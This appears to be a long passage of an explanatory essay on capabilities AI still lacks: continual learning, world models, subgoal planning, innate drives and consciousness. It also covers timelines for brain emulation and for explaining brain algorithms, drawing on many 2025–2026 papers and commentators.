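Developers can put new information in the context window, the text a model can work with at one time, instead of changing the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the capacity of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as about two million tokens, or 25 novels. Dwarkesh Patel puts the number of words a person hears and reads at about 32,000 a day, so this window would hold about a month and a half of them. Filling it takes a lot of computation, because doubling the text quadruples the comparisons that a standard transformer model makes between tokens.

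When the context window fills up, the software has to discard or summarise some of its contents. Patel complains that the programming tool Claude Code will reverse an optimisation he worked out with it earlier in a session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

External notes last longer. The software saves facts in a database, and the model searches it when needed, which is how chatbots appear to remember their users. This works very well for plain facts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model that was always given the right article answered 91% of questions about recent disasters fully correctly, better than any version that had to learn the articles. Real systems must first find the right article. They must also ignore irrelevant notes, and *When Memories Get Good* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 always brought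 up a note about apples. It predicts that better use of notes will provide a practical form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027.

Patel's deeper objection is that notes can't convey a skill. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model can have a million tokens of instructions, write programs to do what it can't do itself, and restart from exactly the same state as often as its user likes. This is convincing for office work, where a program or checklist can often replace practice. It is less convincing for work that depends on judgement built up over many cases, because even an expert may be unable to write that judgement down.

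### Small added modules

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of new ones. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds to these the product of two narrow tables of numbers. If each table is 16 numbers wide, together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the layer has weights. A developer can remove the added weights to get the original model back.

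LoRA trains a small added module and leaves the original weights unchanged, but this protects old knowledge only while the module is off. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the score on other facts still fell by 71% with LoRA, compared with 89% when every weight could change. A small module also has limited capacity. *Transformer* compares modules to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe, but it would take a great many to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

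A system that keeps a separate module for each lesson has to choose which to use, and modules used together can interfere with each other. O'Neill and colleagues trained each new module to respond to different aspects of the input than the earlier modules did. This reduced the overlap between modules, but accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts hardly changed (46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the separation).

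### Updating the weights with less damage

Like the hippocampus, Lin and colleagues' own method gives each memory its own place. They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. To teach it a fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the model used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on other facts fell by only 11%.

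Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory slots to an existing model with half a billion parameters. Forgetting was again slight, but the score on a medical exam rose by only 2.5 percentage points, less than with LoRA or full finetuning. This may be because Lin and colleagues' model had the slots from the start of its training.

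Shenfeld and colleagues instead use models' ability to learn within a conversation. A model with 7 billion parameters chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own, but for all of them when its instructions included a suitable demonstration. In self-distillation, the model with the demonstration teaches the same model without it. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, the corrections stay small and disturb less of what the student already knows.

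With this method, one model learned three skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. It also answered 89% of questions about recent disasters fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers. The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains. The method also depends on the model being a good teacher. It did worse than ordinary training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

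Learning three skills is a short test compared with a lifetime of learning. When O'Neill and colleagues tried similar self-teaching on their stream of twenty facts, the model answered only 27–31% of questions about earlier facts, compared with 46% after ordinary training on varied examples. Their main model had 4 billion parameters, so it may have been too small to teach itself well. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained their model on the disaster articles in one batch, which is easier than learning twenty facts one at a time. Nobody has shown that either method still works after thousands of updates.

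Other systems change some of their weights while in use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model compresses the text it is reading into its weights by training on it briefly. At 128,000 tokens, this is 2.7 times as fast as comparing every token with all the others. However, the changes are reset for each new text, so the method can replace a long context window but doesn't provide long-term memory.

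In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights by writing programs. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out, each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Most sessions produced no usable edit, and two of the smaller models broke themselves.

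### Layers that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google Research, extends fast and slow learning from two speeds to several. Its design, Hope, passes information through a series of blocks. Some update their weights often as the model reads, so they adapt to the current text, while others update rarely and preserve what came earlier.

The researchers tested this by having models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned from its context did much worse after learning both than when it learned each language separately. A version with three extra levels of memory scored close to the results from learning the languages separately.

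The full Hope design also replaces the mechanism a Transformer uses to look back at earlier tokens, which makes it worse at finding exact details. On one test of extracting information from documents, it scored 41.9%, compared with 67.3% for a Transformer. A variant that keeps the Transformer's mechanism avoids most of this loss. The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the language test used only two languages in sequence, so it is unclear whether the design would help a frontier model learn for months.

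Besides forgetting old knowledge, networks that train on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, and his colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used units to prevent this loss. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the same ideas. His group has good evidence that resetting units preserves the ability to learn, but preserving old knowledge in a large language model is a different problem.

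### The dispute over how much it matters

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning would seriously limit what AI could do. He thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of raw intelligence. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the gap is serious. Patel added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that robots already have good enough bodies, since people can learn to operate them remotely with very little training, but that they lack a learner that picks up tasks as easily as the operators do.

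Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert expects larger and better-engineered systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a special breakthrough.

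Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of Patel's argument but thinks the gap is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could let AI learn the same way if models became better at judging their own work and learned more from each attempt. Both abilities are improving. If Greenblatt is right, solving catastrophic forgetting would not be enough, because a model that retained every correction would still have to identify the right ones to make.

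The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, a date four years earlier than Patel's. He expects AI to automate programming first and then speed up research on everything else. His date therefore depends on the feedback between AI and AI research, which hasn't yet clearly become self-sustaining.

### Douglas's prediction at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true in the sense that matters to Patel. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the reasoning models companies use still need repeated guidance, like new employees. Devotion sells a remedy, so its account of the problem isn't neutral. But even this remedy leaves the frontier model's weights unchanged. It learns how an organisation works and uses this to improve the instructions the model receives.

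Products released since October take two approaches. Meta's Muse Wonder has a feature called Active Memory that retains relevant information across conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*. Meta's description doesn't indicate that the model's weights change. Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, has a platform that changes the weights of an open model by collecting feedback on how it performs at a customer's work and retraining it automatically. Inc. Russia reported in November that the platform is now open to the public and that customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. This retraining is much closer to learning on the job, but it adapts a model to one customer's tasks, and there are no published figures for what the retrained models forget. Engram, co-founded by Jessy Lin, the first author of the memory-slot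 experiment, also wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights.

No leading company appears to have released a frontier model whose weights keep changing as customers use it, perhaps partly out of caution. Transformer notes that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of testing and aligning AI assume the model stays fixed. A company might therefore have a better method for continual learning than its products suggest.

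The prediction could be called partly right if good notes and long contexts count as a satisfying solution, since both became more useful during the year. Amodei's more modest claim has also gained some support, because fairly simple changes to training prevented much of the forgetting in small models. But these experiments covered only a few skills or, at most, a thousand facts. None produced a model that kept getting better at a job over months, as Patel expects of an employee.

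## World models, long-range planning, innate drives and consciousness

A system that kept learning on the job would still have to predict the results of its actions, divide long projects into steps and prefer some outcomes to others. People do much of this consciously, but nobody has established whether they need to. Researchers have proposed at least part of an algorithm for each of these functions.

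### Prediction in an abstract space

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, suggested in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and tries out alternatives on it before acting. AI researchers disagree about what such a world model should predict. Language models predict tokens of text, and video generators predict pixels. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks neither is a good target, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, a ball 16 pixels across covers at most 0.4% of a 256-by-256-pixel frame. Training on such frames mostly corrects a generator's guesses about the background, such as leaves behind the ball, and hardly penalises it for misplacing the ball.

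LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers, called a representation. The training software hides parts of the video, and a predictor estimates the representation of those parts from what is still visible. In simplified form, the version that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2* minimises

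|P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

where x is the video with parts hidden, y is the complete video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without some such precaution, the encoder could produce the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction perfect and useless. Because the encoder learns together with the predictor, it can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf, and keep the path of the ball.

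Assran and colleagues trained this model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second predictor, which estimates how an arm's movements will change the scene. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the robot searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture's representation. It picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports a planning time of about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a similar method that generates pixels. One drawback is that people can't inspect the predictions by eye.

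Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. But predicting tokens can produce a world model, at least in a small domain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite a language model trained only on chess games in written notation, in which a researcher found an encoding of the board's 64 squares and an estimate of the opponent's strength.

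### Tests of physical understanding

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for AI in *IntPhys 2*. In one scene, a ball rolls towards a brick and either bounces off or passes through it. They treated a model's prediction error as its surprise, which should be greater for the impossible video.

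People judged 96% of the videos correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and a model that predicts pixels scored 53.8%. On an older test with simpler scenes, an earlier JEPA had scored 98% and the same pixel model 59%. Predicting in an abstract space therefore gave a large advantage in simple scenes but only a small one in realistic scenes, where a moving camera may lose sight of an object for several seconds.

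Other tests from 2025 found similar gaps. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes one in which models did much worse than people at anticipating events in everyday videos. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) found that five models also did worse than 517 people when they had to explore small grid worlds and then fill in hidden parts, notice changed rules and make plans.

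By 2026, frontier models could answer well-defined physics questions almost perfectly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and attributed the apparent shortfall in their scores to faulty questions and grading. Physical problems presented in videos are still difficult for models. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), the best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored only about 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers.

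In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this difficulty. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as a box just before or just past the point where it would fall off a table. Each of 11 video models continued both pictures in each pair, and a pair counted only if both continuations were right. The best model succeeded on 18.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model can score below chance because one that always shows the box falling gets half the pictures right but none of the pairs. The scoring also counted unclear videos as wrong.

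When Luo and colleagues told the best model what would happen, its score rose to 73.7%, so it could often draw the right outcome but not predict it. A model that answered in words did better with the same kind of picture. When the researchers moved objects in equal steps, this model changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and on only 15% of the others. The video models changed theirs about equally often on both. A program-writing agent that measured distances in the picture came close to the true tipping point, and giving its measurements to a physics simulator changed only four of 761 predictions. Reading the exact state of the scene was therefore harder than working out the physics.

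This is strong evidence against treating current video generators as world models. It is not evidence for LeCun's alternative, because none of the 11 models was a JEPA. It also doesn't settle how people model the world. Luo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the brain runs approximate simulations of physical scenes, but neuroscientists can't yet specify how the brain represents a scene or what it leaves out.

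### Dividing a long aim into subgoals

A world model predicts the result of a plan, but a planner must still choose which plans to try. A task with 20 steps and four possible actions at each step has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible action sequences. Given three evenly spaced intermediate states to pass through, the planner can instead solve four problems of five steps each, which leaves 4 × 4⁵, or 4,096, sequences to consider.

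People seem to plan in this way. In a 2011 experiment by José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, participants steered a truck to collect a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped further from the truck without changing the total length of the journey. The participants' brains then produced a signal like the one for a disappointing reward, although the final goal had not changed. This suggests that the brain tracks progress towards subgoals separately, but the experimenters had chosen the subgoal.

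Theories of planning have the same gap. In 1999, Richard Sutton and two colleagues formalised a subtask as an "option", defined by the situations in which it can start, a rule for acting and a condition for stopping. "Leave the house" can start in any room and stops outside the front door. The theory explains how to learn and plan with options, but not how to choose which ones to have. Researchers have proposed looking for bottlenecks, such as doorways, or for states that many successful routes share. These rules work in mazes, but nobody knows how to find the equivalent of a doorway in writing a book. Yuu Jinnai and colleagues proved in 2019 that even with a perfect map, choosing the smallest set of options that makes planning fast enough is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. People presumably use shortcuts that work well enough, but nobody can say what they are.

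*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predicted states become subgoals for the next level, down to individual movements. With three levels, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a single level, and planning took less computation. The higher levels kept information about the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead.

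In object-handling tasks, fast and slow features changed at similar rates, and the higher levels dropped little detail. The researchers also fixed the number of levels and the time step of each by hand, so subgoals come at set intervals, whether or not the task naturally divides there.

### Long tasks without a theory of planning

Language models have meanwhile become much better at long tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, around 270 times GPT-4's. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower bound and can't be used to tell whether the next model is better.

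Developers achieved this without solving the problem of how to choose subgoals. They trained models on text in which people had already broken down many tasks, then rewarded whatever led to success. Human-level performance on software tasks of up to about two working days evidently doesn't require a theory of how to choose subgoals.

The result is weaker evidence about projects that last months. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need, so a longer horizon may partly reflect better knowledge or fewer slips rather than better planning. Its tasks also have clear goals, whereas part of a long project is deciding what to aim for. Long projects also give a model more chances to fail. If a model had a 50% chance of completing each of ten 16-hour stages, it would finish all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, unless it noticed its failures and tried again. Learning from earlier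 stages would help, but current models lack the lasting memory this requires.

### Where drives come from

Planning needs goals, but temporal-difference learning does not explain where its reward comes from. Steven Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone propose that innate circuits supply it. In Byrnes's account, the brain has a learning part, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which starts life with almost no knowledge. A separate steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. These respond to inputs such as blood sugar, pain and crude patterns of sight and sound, and produce the signals that train the rest of the brain.

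Genes can't refer to concepts a person has yet to learn. Marblestone uses spiders to explain how the brain might get around this. An innate circuit could make a person flinch at any small, dark, scuttling shape. Some neurons in the brain's learning part would then learn to predict the flinch from whatever else the brain knows. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" alone would cause alarm, even though no gene encodes the sentence. In this way, a few simple detectors could attach feelings to ideas that did not exist when the detectors evolved.

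Some evidence fits the proposal. Transformer mentions that newborns only minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns. The best-understood drive is hunger. In 2011, Scott Sternson's group used light to activate a group of neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes. The group later found that mice learn to avoid flavours and places associated with this activity, which would be expected if the activity acts as a negative reward.

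Nobody has a comparable account of most human drives. Researchers can't list the inputs to curiosity, pride or the wish for a particular person's approval, or explain how the brain weighs one drive against another. In 2025, Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons in mice that respond to isolation and others that respond to company. This begins to explain social needs, but is far from explaining why people care what absent strangers think of them. Byrnes has only tentatively sketched how human social instincts might work. His division of the brain is also disputable, since the cortex may begin with more built-in structure than he assumes.

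Engineers haven't specified people's innate drives either. LeCun's design for an intelligent agent has a module called the intrinsic cost, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as containing basic drives. One example is not wasting energy, but somebody would have to specify the rest. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected this part of the problem, and that evolution's reward signals may help to explain why people learn from so little data. If he is right, the missing knowledge matters for performance. Otherwise, developers can keep using simpler rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a machine could do a person's work without having human drives.

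### An adversarial test of two theories of consciousness

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so that a person can report it, remember it and reason with it. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcasting. Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

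*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared the two theories directly. Supporters of each theory and a neutral team agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before seeing any results. The neutral team recorded brain activity in 256 people using scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes. Participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for rare targets.

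| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The front as well as the back | The back, with nothing added by the front | Both revealed faces versus objects, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned; the front added nothing |
| How does the brain maintain the image? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The back showed some lasting activity; the front showed the first burst but not the second |
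| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The planned measure supported neither; a later one found brief links between front and back |

The missing second burst is the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although the method detected it in visual areas. For integrated information theory, the worst result is the lack of lasting synchronisation, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers needed to look for it.

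Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the results did not fully support either theory's central prediction. But the experiment tested where and when activity should occur under each theory, not the mathematical or computational idea behind it, so supporters can revise the anatomy and keep the theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for testing both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more freely.

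### A workspace inside a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents evidence of a similar structure in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find what the model is ready to talk about, the researchers calculated which patterns of internal activity make it more likely to produce each token, immediately or later, on average across 1,000 texts. Together, they call these patterns the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer.

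The J-space does more than prepare words. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained nine and then seven. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then said the language was French and the country's old currency was the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space damaged the model's reasoning but left its prose fluent. This division between flexible and automatic processing emerged in training rather than by design.

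The model only partly resembles the brain, because information passes through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They point out that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and they doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self. Their praise is not independent confirmation, since the discovery favours their theory and they suggested some of the experiments. The finding supports the idea that a workspace is useful for flexible reasoning, but it can't show that having one makes a system conscious. The Anthropic researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

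### Human-level performance and the explanation of experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness (having information available for reasoning and report) from phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like). Performance tests can detect only the effects of access consciousness. David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of explaining experience, argues that someone could explain every function of the brain and still not know why any of them comes with a feeling. If he is right, engineers could reproduce all those functions without solving the hard problem. Supporters of integrated information theory think that an ordinary computer could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

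Dehaene and Naccache reject this separation. They expect the hard problem to disappear once scientists explain in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information, because they think nothing further needs explaining. On either view, engineers only need to build the functions, and training may build them before anyone understands them, as it seems to have done with the J-space.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that, for any fixed algorithm mathematicians could trust, they can see the truth of a statement it cannot prove. He concludes that conscious understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he is right, no program could achieve human-level AI. Critics usually reply that his argument requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and that they don't know this.

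Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, thinks feelings let an animal weigh competing needs when it has no ready response, so explaining experience would also help explain drives and flexible choice. But even if feelings do this in animals, a machine might not need them, and training might produce something that works as well before developers understand how feelings work.

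## How long these functions may stay unexplained, and whether AI must wait

One way to look for the missing explanations is to map the brain's wiring and try to simulate it on a computer. If a complete map revealed the brain's algorithms, AI developers could copy them.

### From wiring maps to working brains

A connectome records which neurons connect to which others and where the synapses are. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images contain little information about the molecules that determine how strong each synapse is. They also can't show when the neurons fired while the animal was alive, or the rule by which experience changed their connections. AI researchers interested in credit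 assignment and continual learning would most like to copy that rule.

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. It covers about 300 neurons and 5,000 chemical synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten more worm connectomes since then, yet no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. In one experiment it describes, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and no simulation yet includes them.

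Data on the worm's neural activity are scarce too, since the best recordings cover only about half its neurons. BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, models 136 neurons inside a virtual body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Its developers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings of real ones. Another team used recordings from 284 worms to train artificial networks that could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. If more data kept improving the predictions as it did in that study, reaching 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

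In 2024, researchers published the wiring of a whole adult female fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built on this map. The group fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let activity spread through the connections. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. A map and very simple model neurons can therefore explain some behaviour. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model doesn't fly, court or learn.

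The largest comparable map of a mouse brain, from 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The machine could hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody had the data needed to make that network behave like a brain.

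*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main barrier to better emulations is "not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data. This conclusion applies to brain emulation, which aims to match a particular biological system. Building AI by another route requires much less of that data, and perhaps none.

### What emulation may cost

Each neuron in the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 to map. Recent projects on small animals have cut this to about $100, but Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Proofreading has been the most expensive step. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that human proofreading of a whole mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER,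 software that reduces this work about 80-fold. If it did so across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one for tens of billions by the late 2040s. He says costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. His central estimate depends on equipment prices continuing to fall, because he thinks the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the 2025 report, also expects human brain emulation to be a few decades away.

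Emulating a brain would not by itself explain how it works. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of their microprocessor, and standard methods still failed to reveal how it processed information. An emulated brain would still make specific theories much easier to test, since researchers could repeat an experiment on the same brain as often as they liked and change one connection at a time. If Schons's dates are right, though, a human brain emulation would come too late to guide AI developers if they build human-level AI in the next decade or so.

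### How long past explanations took

Past cases give a rough idea of how long explanations take. The measure here is the number of years from a clear question to an algorithm that most researchers accepted:

| Question | When it became clear | Accepted algorithm | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can a network with several layers learn? | 1958, with the perceptron | 1986, backpropagation | 28 |
| How does the brain learn to predict reward? | 1972, with a theory of learning from surprise | 1997, temporal-difference learning | 25 |
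| How does the brain track which way an animal is facing? | 1984, with the discovery of direction-sensitive neurons in rats | 2017, a ring of neurons in the fly | 33 |
| How does the brain locate a sound from the delay between the ears? | 1907, with Lord Rayleigh's experiments | 1990, delay lines in the barn owl | 83 |

The perceptron, an early artificial network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, could learn in only one layer. According to Transformer, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules instead by 1971. A few people worked out backpropagation during the 1970s, but it became widely known only in 1986.

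The answers from animals are more limited than the table suggests. In the fly, a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. In the owl, signals from the two ears travel along fibres of different lengths, and a neuron responds when both signals arrive at the same time, but mammals seem to locate sounds differently. Some neuroscientists also dispute the account of reward.

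The median of the four cases is about 30 years, but this leaves out every problem that nobody has solved. Since at least 1989, researchers have asked how the brain assigns credit and how a network can avoid catastrophic forgetting. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed consciousness as a problem for neuroscience in 1990, and the theory of options made the choice of subgoals a precise problem in 1999. By 2026, the first two problems had been open for at least 37 years, consciousness for 36 and the choice of subgoals for 27.

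Medical researchers have a similar difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They count each patient for as long as they observed them. Applied to the eight problems, this method gives:

- After 25 years, researchers solved one of the eight, leaving 7/8 unsolved.
- Six problems lasted at least 28 years, and researchers solved one of them then, leaving 5/6 of that group.
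- Five lasted at least 33 years, and researchers solved one of them then, leaving 4/5.

The estimated chance that a problem stays open for 37 years is 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 58%. The typical wait is therefore longer than 37 years, but eight cases are too few to estimate how much longer.

Even this estimate is probably too optimistic for the functions that remain. In the solved cases, experimenters could measure the inputs and outputs, such as drops of juice or the direction of a fly's body. They can't do this for the wish for approval or a plan to write a book. The starting dates are also debatable. If the first case began in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their analysis of the perceptron's limits, the wait was 17 years instead of 28.

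In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far. Under the rule, a problem open for t years has a y/(t + y) chance of being solved within the next y years. A problem open for 37 years has a 10/47, or 21%, chance of being solved within ten years. The rule doesn't account for changes in the pace of research, so the real chance may be higher if better tools and AI speed up neuroscience.

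AI developers often have not had to wait for these answers. Engineers had temporal-difference learning about a decade before neuroscientists recognised it in the activity of dopamine neurons. They have also used backpropagation for 40 years, although no one has established what the brain does instead.

### A rough ranking

The table applies the three tests to the seven candidates. It starts with the function likely to stay unexplained the longest:

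| Function | Algorithm test | Brain test | Performance test | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consciousness | Fails: no agreed task to solve | Fails: two leading theories both missed predictions | Can't be applied | Researchers disagree about what needs explaining |
| 2. Innate drives | Partial for hunger, fails for most others | Good evidence on hunger in mice | Ability tests leave them out | Nobody can list the inputs to most human drives |
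| 3. Long-range planning | Partial: methods exist once subgoals are chosen | Signs that the brain tracks subgoals | Passes for about two days of software work, untested over months | No general rule for choosing subgoals |
| 4. Learning from few examples | Partial: models learn within a conversation | Fails: no agreed source of human efficiency | Passes in some games, unproven in new jobs | Several explanations, none measured separately |
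| 5. World models | Partial: several methods learn to predict | Fails: the brain's way of representing scenes is unknown | Near-perfect on written physics, poor on video | Good methods for machines, little knowledge of the brain's |
| 6. Continual learning | Partial: replay and selective updates | A well-supported outline, without the rules for selecting memories | Fails for lasting learning | A clear problem with partial solutions |
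| 7. Credit assignment | Passes: backpropagation | Undecided, with first direct evidence of separate teaching signals | Passes | Specific theories that experiments can compare |

This ranking is a judgement, and the functions in the middle could easily change places. Ranking the gaps by how much they matter to AI would give a different order. A machine may not need the top two functions to do a person's work, whereas continual learning, ranked sixth, is the clearest example of something an employee does that a frontier model can't.

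### The case for not waiting

Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for relying on computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that let a machine find those contents itself.

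If he is right, AI doesn't have to wait for anyone to explain how people plan or picture a room. But the essay doesn't imply that existing methods are sufficient. Search and learning are algorithms too, and somebody had to invent backpropagation and the Transformer before more computing power could help much. The lesson is a good argument against waiting for neuroscience, but a much weaker argument that AI needs no new learning methods.

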